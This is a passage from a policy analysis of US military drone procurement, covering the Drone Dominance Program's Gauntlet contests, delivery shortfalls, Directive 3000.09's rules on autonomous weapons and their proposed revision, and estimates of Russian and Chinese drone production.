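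Extra money would have achieved little while approvals held up the orders, but a colonel with permission to buy drones gains very little without a budget for them. In October 2026, fifteen months after signing the memo, Hegseth was still asking Congress for $50 billion to expand production of drones and other robotic systems, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

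## Buying and testing drones in bulk since the memo

The memo let colonels buy drones in small numbers. To buy them in bulk, the Pentagon relies mainly on the Drone Dominance Program, which it launched in December 2025 with $1.1 billion to spend over two years. The program has four contests, called "Gauntlets", in which military operators fly companies' small one-way attack drones at mock targets. The highest-ranked companies win orders for thousands of drones.

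The Pentagon announces its prices and quantities before each contest. A company entering the long-range category of the second Gauntlet knew that first place would bring an order for 8,000 drones at $4,500 each, or $36 million, and could use that prospect to raise money for a factory. In return, companies take most of the risk. The first request to industry, quoted by DefenseScoop, stated that "Vendors will bear development and manufacturing risk".

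The program's goals have become more modest. In December 2025 the U.S. Army described a plan to buy 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in the first round and 150,000 at $2,300 each in the last, with about 340,000 drones bought for $1 billion across all rounds. By June 2026 the goal was "more than 200,000" by 2027 and a final price of about $3,000 per drone, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

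The lower total is more realistic, because the original budget seems to have left little or nothing for warheads. In the second round, a warhead and its fuze add $3,250 to the cost of a drone, and at least 60 percent of the drones must have a fuze with a live or training charge. If the first round cost the planned $150 million, the second will bring total spending to about $507 million. At $3,000 per drone and with the same share of warheads, the remaining money would buy about 120,000 more drones, for a total of roughly 210,000.

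Officials have justified the program mainly by pointing to Ukraine. In written testimony to the Senate in March 2026, Owen West, then the program's senior adviser, said that small attack drones cause most casualties in Ukraine. In June he referred only to "our adversaries".

### How a Gauntlet works

S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official invitation to the second round, describes four stages.

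Companies first apply with a full parts list, photographs of their factory and evidence of production in the past year. Those that meet the basic conditions go to a qualifying event at their own expense, with their own pilots and at least 20 drones that they will not get back. A long-range drone must fly at least 10 kilometers. A close-quarters drone must fly through a window and into the next room amid radio interference like that in a city. In June 2026, 49 companies brought 79 designs to Camp Grayling in Michigan, and 19 companies advanced, according to *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry* (Terrill, 2026).

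The third stage tests production. Each remaining company receives a paid order for 120 drones, due two weeks before the final. A company that misses the deadline is eliminated and forfeits the payment.

Only military operators fly in the final, after the companies have trained them for about three days. In the long-range category, they must find, identify and hit targets 5 to 20 kilometers away. In the close-quarters category, they attack inside buildings, trenches and tunnels from less than 2 kilometers away. The companies do not know the full scenarios in advance and should not expect to talk to the operators during them.

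The three parts of the score are the drone's performance, the operators' opinions, and the company's supply chain and factory. Performance includes how quickly an operator can launch, how accurately the drone strikes and how well it copes with jamming. DroneXL (2026) reported that the Pentagon published the scoring method along with the ranking after the first Gauntlet. It published only the ranking after the second, so outsiders cannot tell how far a large factory made up for poor accuracy in that round.

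About five winners in each category receive orders for 4,000 to 8,000 drones. The long-range drones cost $4,500, or $7,750 with a warhead, and the close-quarters ones cost $3,500, or $6,750 with a warhead. Of the 60,000 drones planned, the companies have to supply only 27,000 with a live warhead. Another 9,000 would have training charges, and most of the rest would arrive with neither.

The second round also bars batteries and motors from China and the other countries covered by the bans. Hegseth's program therefore goes further than section 848 requires, as the two memos he rescinded did.

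### The first two rounds

| | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Fort Benning, Georgia | Fort Carson, Colorado |
| Time | February to March 2026 | Late summer 2026 |
| Companies in the final | 25 | 19 |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Operators' training on each drone | Two hours | About three days |
| Price per drone | $5,000 | $4,500 or $3,500 |
| Planned orders | 30,000 | About 60,000 |

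Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* gives the number of flights in the first Gauntlet. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* reports two hours of training for the first round and four days for the second. The longer training makes the second round a better test of what a drone can do, but it shows less about how easily a soldier can learn to fly it.

The Shrike 10 Fiber, a drone from the British-Ukrainian partnership Skycutter, scored highest in the first round. It trails up to 12.4 miles of cable, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. An enemy cannot jam a cable with radio signals. Neros, a California startup founded by drone racers, came second with 87.5 points.

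The Pentagon announced the results of the second Gauntlet in mid-September. Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the long-range category, and Neros won the close-quarters category. Neros also came third at long range, so its orders total 14,000 drones, almost a quarter of the planned purchase. Perennial received an order for 8,000 (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*).

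Officials presented the second-round results as a large improvement. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that all 11 designs in the long-range category reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of drones had reached 10 kilometers in the first round. The drones probably did improve, but the two figures measure different things. The 24 percent seems to be a share of individual drones, while a design could count among the 11 by reaching 15 kilometers once. Every company also had to attempt both kinds of mission in the first round, but companies could specialize in the second, and the qualifier had already removed designs that could not fly 10 kilometers.

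### Whether a Gauntlet can replace operational testing

The request for the second round calls the final "operational testing". The term is reasonable because service members fly the drones in realistic scenarios with jamming, and the companies cannot rehearse those scenarios. The final also compares 23 designs on the same range within a few weeks, which the Pentagon's traditional tests rarely do.

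A contest is designed to find the best drone on offer, which may not be good enough. The Pentagon has published no minimum hit rate for the final, although it may choose fewer than five winners in a category. An operational test checks whether a particular weapon works well and safely enough for ordinary units to use in combat. The table compares what a contest and an operational test could each reveal about five common risks.

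| Risk | Gauntlet II | A full operational test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jamming | Whether the drone copes with interference on one range | Whether it copes with copies of particular enemy jammers, and with an enemy who changes tactics |
| Fuze safety | Frequent faults, from a few live charges | Rarer faults, if testers fire enough live charges |
| Batteries | Flight range, and the country of origin | Wear and failures over weeks of charging and rough handling |
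| Cybersecurity | Very little about the drone itself | Whether hostile specialists can take control of it |
| Autonomous targeting | Whether the software can follow and hit a target | How often it picks the wrong object, such as a civilian truck or a decoy |

The number of flights limits what the Pentagon can learn from the tests. In Gauntlet II, each design flew about 80 times, by day and night and with varying levels of interference. If a drone succeeded in 60 of 80 flights, its true success rate could plausibly be about 65 to 85 percent. Two drones next to each other in the ranking may therefore be equally good, even though a difference of one place changes the order by 1,000 drones.

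The problem is worse for explosives, because each company had to supply only ten live charges with its 120 drones. A fuze that went off too early once in a thousand uses would almost certainly pass such a trial, but if every design had that fault, the 27,000 live warheads would cause about 27 accidents. The main protection is therefore the joint safety review of the weapon. Companies do not need its approval to enter the qualifier, where they use training charges, but they need either approval or a waiver before the final. The request does not state who may grant a waiver or on what grounds.

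The request sets cybersecurity standards for the computer systems on which companies store government information, but it does not require anyone to try to hack the drones. About half the companies in the final already had products on the Pentagon's Blue UAS lists, according to Terrill, so those products had at least been through a separate check.

The scoring also encourages autonomy. The request lists several features that could distinguish a drone from its competitors, including automated target recognition, navigation to a search area and software that continues the mission after the command link is cut. None of these is compulsory, and a drone with only one of them could still be semi-autonomous. Neros's winning drone flies itself to a target that the operator has selected. But a drone with all three features might be able to find and attack a target that nobody had chosen, which would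 make it an autonomous weapon. The request does not mention Directive 3000.09, and companies are not asked whether their drone is semi-autonomous or autonomous.

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, probably does not oversee these purchases, because the request gives it no role and its legal duties mainly cover the largest programs. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that Hegseth ordered the office's authorized civilian staff cut from 126 to 30 in May 2025, and that its oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173 within a year. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's staff said the services could use one of the fast purchasing routes to avoid certain tests.

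The Defense Innovation Unit runs the program with the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges. The Defense Innovation Unit wants to buy more than 200,000 drones, so it has a reason to judge the results generously. Companies may also change their drones between the qualifier and the final, and the request allows further design changes during delivery. A military unit could therefore receive a drone that differs from the one the operators flew in testing.

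### Deliveries, delays and audits

The companies that won orders in March 2026 had about five months to deliver. By June they had shipped 2,960 of 20,000 drones, and the military had accepted 1,040, all of them from Neros, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026).

The most recent detailed count is from 25 August, after the deadline. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that, according to the program's public tracker, the companies had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, and only three of the 11 companies had finished. Some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection, and the military had not yet accepted any from Skycutter, ModalAI or Ukrainian Defense Drones. Because Ukrainian Defense Drones had delivered 2,000, the military had accepted at most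 about 11,400 in total. Roblin could not tell whether inspectors had found faulty parts or were just slow.

Officials have claimed larger orders than the tracker listed. In June, Travis Metz, the program's manager, said, "We have ordered 30,000", while the tracker listed 20,000. One winner, Napatree, had not yet received a contract, but no order exceeded 3,000 drones, so its missing order explains less than a third of the difference.

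Roblin attributes the delays to a shortage of legal parts, including motors, batteries, sensors and chips, across nearly the whole industry. The approvals that Hegseth had relaxed probably had little to do with the delays. Ukraine and Russia make millions of drones a year with cheap Chinese parts that the US military may not use. Senators had doubted in March that American factories could keep up, according to GovWin IQ's *Defense Wants To Dominate Drones But Faces A Thin Industrial Base* (2026). The Pentagon expected a shortage and hoped its orders would persuade suppliers to expand. But the second round almost triples the number of drones on order and tightens the rules on batteries and motors, two of the scarce parts, so more delays seem likely. Companies that deliver late lose 20 percent of the price, and after eight months the Pentagon may cancel the rest.

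The memo promised every squad expendable drones by the end of 2026, which Breaking Defense gives as the end of fiscal 2026, or 30 September. The Pentagon probably missed that date, because the first round had supplied at most 22,320 drones and no second-round drones were due by then. Half of the second-round drones are due within two and a half months of the order, around mid-December, and the other half by early 2027. If every company kept to this schedule, the two rounds would have supplied about 52,000 drones by the end of the calendar year. In the first round, however, companies had shipped only about 15 percent after three months. If they have since completed that round but deliver the second at the same slow pace, the total would be about 31,000.

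If the promise covers 10,000 squads, a plausible number for the infantry of all the services, 31,000 drones would be about three for each. Ground controllers are a tighter limit. Companies in the second round supply one set of control equipment for every 20 drones, so all 60,000 would come with just 3,000 sets, and a squad cannot fly its drones without a controller. Some squads will be equipped through the services' own purchases, such as the Marine Corps' order of about 8,000 drones from Neros. Still, if "every squad" is meant literally, the Pentagon will probably not have met the target by the end of December either.

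In November the Pentagon announced a larger total, saying it had sent more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, at a cost of about $782 million. But more than 24,000 of these were for defending against drones. The total included only about 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

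The announcements of the Gauntlet results gave flights and distances, but no numbers for crashes, duds or injuries. Neither Congress's auditors nor the Pentagon's inspector general appears to have published an audit of the program. GAO's work on the test office identified a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. In June 2026 the inspector general redirected an existing review toward whether counter-drone systems work together, which is a separate subject from the safety of attack drones (DoW OIG, *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2026).

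### A single manager, a new command and $50 billion

While the contests were under way, Hegseth reorganized the related offices. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the single manager for unmanned systems, a post he created in June 2026, now oversees both the task force for drone defenses and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which has become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare.

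Task Force Easy, which started out under the group, works to improve small attack drones quickly. It also has orders to develop training standards, which could partly replace the joint standards that the Joint Chiefs abolished in August 2025.

In the November announcement about Central Command, the Pentagon identified West as chief executive of both the manager's office and Project Agincourt, the team preparing the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. He had led the Defense Innovation Unit while it ran the Gauntlets. Because the manager also oversees operational testing of smaller drones, West is responsible for both buying drones quickly and stopping purchases of drones that are not ready. This should speed up decisions, but it leaves fewer people with both the power and the motive to object.

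In the quoted passages of the announcement, West promised to outdo "any adversary" without naming a country. The deliveries suggest Iran, with which the US was at war in 2026. In June the Army also ordered $68 million of larger drones from Griffon Aerospace to support that war, according to Breaking Defense.

Hegseth used the war in Ukraine to argue for the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he told troops at Quantico in September that the war's lesson was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. He wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over budgets, equipment and careers that the Army or Navy has. The project is named after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where a small English army with longbows defeated a larger French one. That comparison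 is closer to Hicks's argument about Chinese mass than anything in the 2025 memo is, but Vincent does not report Hegseth applying it to China.

The 30 November memo on the command's deadlines gives Project Agincourt until the end of December to consult Congress about its powers, and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander. Vincent quotes West and his deputy as writing that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary law. He could then start much of the work without Congress's approval, but only with powers he already has. The passages Vincent quotes do not mention any foreign country.

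Hegseth asked for the $50 billion at an Army conference on 14 October, calling it a one-time investment. Oliverio treats the sum as separate from the $53.6 billion in the 2027 budget request. But that money also depends on a reconciliation bill, so Hegseth may have been rounding the same request. The budget request divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion for defenses against them
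- $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack
- $4.5 billion for software that lets drones work together
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel

Less than a third would therefore go directly to buying drones and other unmanned systems. That share would still be about 15 times the entire budget of the Drone Dominance Program.

Hegseth told the conference that the military would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems "this year" and millions in later years. The two Gauntlets account for only about 82,000, including drones that companies have yet to build, and the program had not planned to reach hundreds of thousands until 2027. Hegseth did not cite China, Ukraine or Iran in the remarks that Oliverio reports.

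## The autonomous weapons directive and human control

Hegseth loosened the rules on buying and testing small drones but did not change the rules on choosing targets, which are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the first version in November 2012. Hicks signed the current one in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator.

The directive covers weapons in which software helps find, follow or hit a target, including armed drones with homing software. It excludes unarmed drones, mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. The Skycutter drone that won the first Gauntlet is probably excluded because a pilot steers it through a long cable, unless it also carries homing software.

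### Human judgment, and the "human in the loop"

The main rule in the Department of Defense directive is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down a missile, so they exercise most of their judgment beforehand, when deciding when to switch the defenses on. A commander sending a drone to look for artillery has much more time.

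A commander can therefore exercise judgment before launch. The weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input from an operator. A commander who sets the type of target, the search area and the time limit could meet this standard even if nobody sees the target before the drone hits it.

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, and the phrase does not appear in it. Many people, including some officers, believe that it does require one. Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, made this claim in February 2021. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* responds, "He is simply wrong." Michael Horowitz, who ran the office that receives requests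 for senior review, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The mistake may lead lawmakers to rely on a ban that does not exist and discourage officers from asking for weapons that the policy allows.

### Testing

The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, including cheap ones that the Pentagon's independent test office does not oversee. Testers have to check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it can withstand a cyberattack. They also have to look for unanticipated behavior.

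The Gauntlets probably do not meet this standard by themselves, because the second round's rules did not require anyone to try to hack the drones. The Pentagon may be doing the cyber testing separately.

The directive sets no minimum accuracy. It asks the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The people who set the thresholds therefore determine how strict the tests are.

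When developers change a weapon's software, the directive also requires testers to check that its critical safety features still work, using automated tools and simulation where they can. This partly fills a gap in Hegseth's 2025 memo, which requires only a security check after nightly retraining. A unit that installed nightly updates on armed homing drones without a safety test could comply with the memo and still break the directive.

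Before a weapon that needs senior review can reach troops, the directive requires testers to have shown that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. A drone that starts attacking the wrong vehicles needs corrected software within hours, and an approval process that takes months would leave the fault in place or ground the drone.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

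The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

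The defensive exemptions cover only weapons that target equipment. A gun that automatically fires at people approaching a base would need senior review, even with a supervisor watching. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which was not in the Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive, makes it easier to put automatic defenses on a drone boat.

An exempt weapon still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are also supposed to require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. So if officials followed the directive, the Pentagon has records explaining why each homing drone did not need senior review.

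For weapons that are not exempt, the first review mainly covers plans. Officials check that the design allows for human judgment, limits where and how long the weapon can attack, and accounts for the danger to people and objects that are not targets. At the second review, they ask for evidence, including test results, operator training, a completed legal review and a system for detecting when conditions in the field have changed. A working group of specialists supports them and can advise a military service on whether its weapon needs review.

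A finished product, such as a drone that a company designed with its own money, may face only the second review, because the directive requires both reviews only for weapons that the Pentagon develops and then fields. "Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so troops could try an autonomous weapon on a range before the second approval.

The waiver clause is short and loosely worded. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary to waive the reviews. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for a waiver or require the Pentagon to publish the decision.

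The waiver covers only senior review, so the rules on testing and human judgment stay in force. In the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the need for a legal review. Hicks's version drops that exception, though a separate clause still requires a legal review of every weapon the directive covers. In practice, senior officials no longer have to confirm that the legal review is complete after a waiver.

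### One weapon with two kinds of software

Suppose the Army is considering two versions of a loitering munition that destroys missile launchers. In the first, an operator sees a launcher on a screen and selects it, and the software then follows it even if jamming cuts the link. In the second, a commander marks 10 square kilometers on a map, chooses "missile launcher" from a menu and sets a limit of 30 minutes. The software then finds a launcher and attacks it.

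| | Operator picks the target | Software picks the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Design that allows human judgment | Required | Required |
| Realistic testing and cyber testing | Required | Required |
| Legal review | Required | Required |
| Senior review | Exempt | Required unless waived |
| If the link fails | May continue to the selected target | May continue searching within the approved limits |
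| Person chooses the particular target | Yes | No |

The second version would need review even if the operator could call off the attack, because operator supervision exempts only defensive weapons. The Army also couldn't avoid review by combining both functions in one drone and describing it as mostly semi-autonomous, since a weapon with any autonomous mode loses the exemption. If the Army later changed the target list from missile launchers to all military trucks, it would probably need a new review, because the new targets would differ substantially from those officials had approved.

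The boundary is less clear for weapons that find their target after launch. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if troops use them in a way that makes it likely only the selected targets will be in view when the missile's sensor switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on tactics, and a careless crew could use a semi-autonomous missile much like an autonomous one.

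Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. At 30 kilometers an hour, a tank could have driven 10 kilometers in any direction, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometers. They could easily find tanks that were never part of the formation. The directive does not specify how long an operator's selection stays valid.

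The 2012 version of the directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle never choose new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version omits that sentence. The omission loosens the rules less than it seems to, because a drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. But the sentence would have been worth keeping, because it gave engineers a plain instruction about jamming, which is one of the main reasons to add autonomy.

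### What is known about past reviews

Very little is publicly known about senior reviews of weapons under the directive. The evidence comes mainly from a spokesperson, who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, and another official, who said in August 2023 that the process had started. The Congressional Research Service also found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through a review. In January 2023, an official briefing civil society groups said he could not comment "on individual weapons systems", according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

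The spokesperson's statement could mean that every weapon up to then was exempt from review, or that nobody had proposed one that needed it. It does not clearly rule out waivers, because officials could say that a weapon with a waiver had not been "required" to undergo review. The statement is not evidence that the Pentagon broke its own rules.

The 2023 revision made the process easier to follow without making it much stricter. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense welcomed its flowchart and its new working group. Kahn (2023) similarly argued in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the revision clarified the policy and made few substantial changes. A clearer process might have led to more reviews, but the Pentagon has not published a count of them.

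Nobody has publicly confirmed a review or a waiver for any Replicator weapon. The table shows where the systems identified so far probably stand under the directive, based on what is known about how they work.

| Replicator system | Likely position | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghost-X, C-100, Dive-LD | Outside the directive | Unarmed in the versions described |
| Switchblade 600 | Not reviewed because exempt | An operator picks the target |
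| Altius-600 | Probably exempt | An operator reportedly approves each target, though the drone can do more |
| DroneHunter F700 | Probably exempt | It defends against drones, and its targets are equipment |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Unknown | How it is controlled is not public |
| Uncrewed boats | Unknown | The models, weapons and software are not confirmed |
| Secret systems | Unknown | Nothing is public |

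According to Just Security, both the design of the Altius and the military's procedures leave the final decision to an operator. The exemption is for weapons with no mode in which they are "intended" to function autonomously. The Altius is clearly exempt if engineers have removed or locked that mode, but the case is much weaker if only a training manual forbids troops from using it.

No waiver is publicly known for any weapon, in Replicator or outside it. As deputy secretary until January 2025, Hicks had the power to grant waivers, and she had also promised thousands of drones by a fixed date. There is no evidence that she used the power, but the waiver rule relied on her to judge urgency fairly when her own deadline gave her a reason to find Replicator's needs urgent.

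### What Congress now has to be told

Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to report more, but it has not taken control of the decisions. A law of December 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. A law passed a year later requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The annual defense law that Trump signed in December 2025 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

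The duty to report waivers to Congress fills an obvious gap, but it came after Replicator's deadline had passed. Better reporting of waivers would still miss any drone that a service wrongly classifies as semi-autonomous, because the service would never ask for a waiver. The most useful extra information for lawmakers would be the written explanations of why particular drones are exempt. They could ask for a sample and have technical staff compare it with what the software can do.

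### Trump's order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on artificial intelligence in the military and intelligence agencies. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that, "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the wider aim is to adopt AI faster and that the memorandum reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements.

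The order followed Hegseth's January 2026 instruction that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. That instruction led to a dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons and other issues. Liang reads the instruction as a sign that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The revision was still pending in late July, and no new text appears to have become public by early December. Officials may have missed the deadline, or they may have finished a revision without publishing it. The milestones for the Autonomous Warfare Command that Vincent listed on 2 December do not include a new directive. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public one, so outsiders cannot yet tell from a published text whether the administration has weakened senior review.

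### The case for revising it

The best argument for updating the directive is that some of its definitions no longer fit the technology. Just Security calls for a limited update and opposes a complete overhaul. It says the Pentagon should clarify how narrowly an operator must define a group of targets and decide how to classify "agentic" AI systems, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

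The directive also focuses on the weapon, while much of the software that shapes an attack now runs on other systems. According to Just Security, AI in the Iran war automated or advised on steps before and after troops aimed and fired. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lets software identify and rank possible targets, as long as an operator selects which ones to engage. An operator who approves 100 suggested targets an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each. That operator is in the loop, but may exercise less judgment than a commander who spends an hour planning where one autonomous drone can search.

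The argument about speed is harder to answer. If ten companies each made substantial changes to their targeting software four times a year, the reviewing officials would have to make 40 fielding decisions a year, for drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. They could instead approve a family of drones within stated limits and review only changes that went beyond those limits. The directive already allows something close to this, since an earlier approval covers later versions that are not substantially different. A revised directive could give examples of substantial differences.

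There is no public evidence that the directive has delayed a weapon. Supporters of revision could argue that companies and officers may avoid autonomous designs to escape a review involving some of the most senior people in the Pentagon. This is plausible, and Pelini, an official who worked on drones, thought the rules were stricter than they are. But if misunderstanding is the cause, the remedy is clearer wording and better training, neither of which requires weakening the review.

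### The case against a fast rewrite

On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the order. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to accidental attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host US bases. The host government might then restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy could also cause such an attack deliberately by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

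Gallego argued from military advantage, rather than from the moral objections that critics of autonomous weapons often raise and many officers will not share. He warned that a mistake by a cheap drone could lead the US to lose the use of an airfield that no number of drones could replace. He did not show that any adversary plans to bring this about, but he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility.

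He also thought the 90 days might be too short to study the effects of each change. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to reducing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's report on the letter includes no response from the Pentagon.

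Ninety days is enough to clarify definitions, but probably too short to design a new review system and test whether it catches dangerous faults. The annual review in NSPM-11 is easier to defend, because AI has changed a lot since January 2023 and small regular revisions are less risky than a large one every decade. They would be safer still if the Pentagon published each text with a short explanation of the changes.

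China is nearly absent from this debate. Gallego wrote of "adversaries" without naming a country. The parts of NSPM-11 that he, DefenseScoop and Just Security quote do not mention China either. Just Security takes its foreign examples from Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Libya.

Supporters and opponents of revising the directive could both find good arguments in a possible war with China over Taiwan. Chinese jamming might cut the links to many American drones, and those that could choose targets themselves would still be useful. Supporters could also point out that warships at sea are easier to tell apart from civilians than soldiers in a city are, though merchant ships would make this harder. Opponents could point out that the US would depend heavily on bases in Japan and access to the Philippines, which would make Gallego's worry about host governments especially serious there.

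### The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons

A directive is Pentagon policy, so the department's leaders can change it whenever they like. Congress can make the directive's rules more lasting by putting them into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the 2027 defense bill. According to Liang, the text mostly follows a proposal by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

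The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would write the existing senior review process into law and add requirements more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected its targets.

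Small drones could struggle to meet these requirements under jamming. An engineer can build in a timer that ends the mission after 30 minutes, but nobody can take manual control of a drone that has lost its radio link. A strict reading of the text might rule out autonomy in the conditions where troops most need it. Keeping records is also difficult when the drone destroys itself on impact, unless it sends the data back first. Congress could solve both problems by allowing preset limits to replace live control and requiring records only where a link exists.

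The draft would also require the Pentagon to keep a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This would be valuable for the cheap attack drones it is now buying in bulk, since the published Gauntlet results contain no figures for crashes or duds. The draft would forbid using autonomy or AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately.

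Enforcement is the weakest point, because the new legal duties will not achieve much if too few people are left to carry them out. The committee made the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected. Hegseth had already cut the director's staff sharply, and the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

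The House version is much looser. It requires the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most decisions to the department. Since Trump had already ordered an update, the House text would add little beyond a list of subjects to think about.

The full House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The full Senate seems not to have passed its own version by mid-October, because *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft at that time.

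*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on 4 December that House and Senate leaders might release a joint text within days. The leaders had agreed to include three bills restricting sales of advanced AI chips, aimed mainly at China. It was not yet clear whether the final version would include the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons. Without them, the Pentagon could still abolish senior review by issuing a new directive, and the law would require it only to notify Congress.

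## How many drones China has and can make

Hegseth wrote in the July 2025 Department of Defense memo that "our adversaries collectively produce millions of cheap drones each year". He gave no source and did not specify whether the drones were military. Most readers would assume they were, because his next sentence is about the growth of military drone production around the world.

The claim is probably true, mostly because of Russia. It reveals very little about how many drones the PLA has.

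### Adding up the "millions"

President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and that about 4,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones were reaching the front each day. The two figures roughly agree, since 4,000 a day is 1.46 million a year. In November 2025, US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Reuters that Russia and Ukraine each produce roughly 4 million drones a year. Growth between 2024 and late 2025 probably explains some of the difference.

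The long-range drones that hit Ukrainian cities are a small part of this total. CSIS (2025) used Ukrainian air force data to show that Russia sharply increased its launches from September 2024 of the Shahed, an Iranian design it now builds itself. But even 1,500 launches a week would use fewer than 80,000 drones a year.

Iran's own output is much harder to estimate. Its army announced a delivery of 1,000 drones in January 2025, but that was a single batch, not a year's production. The table below uses an assumed range of 5,000 to 100,000 a year. Even the top of that range would add only 2.5 percent to Driscoll's figure for Russia, so the uncertainty barely affects the total.

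The best data for China are on civilian exports. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that China exported more than 2.4 million drones in the first half of 2026, about 25 percent more than a year earlier. That implies about 1.9 million in the first half of 2025, and 3.8 million for the whole year if the second half was similar. These figures exclude sales inside China. China's aviation regulator had about 2.2 million drones on its register at the end of 2024, roughly 900,000 more than a year before. Some of that increase came from owners registering older drones late, and other owners never register.

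Chinese military purchases are the weakest part of the calculation. The low estimate leaves them out because China publishes no figure. The high estimate includes a rumored order for about a million drones, spread over two years.

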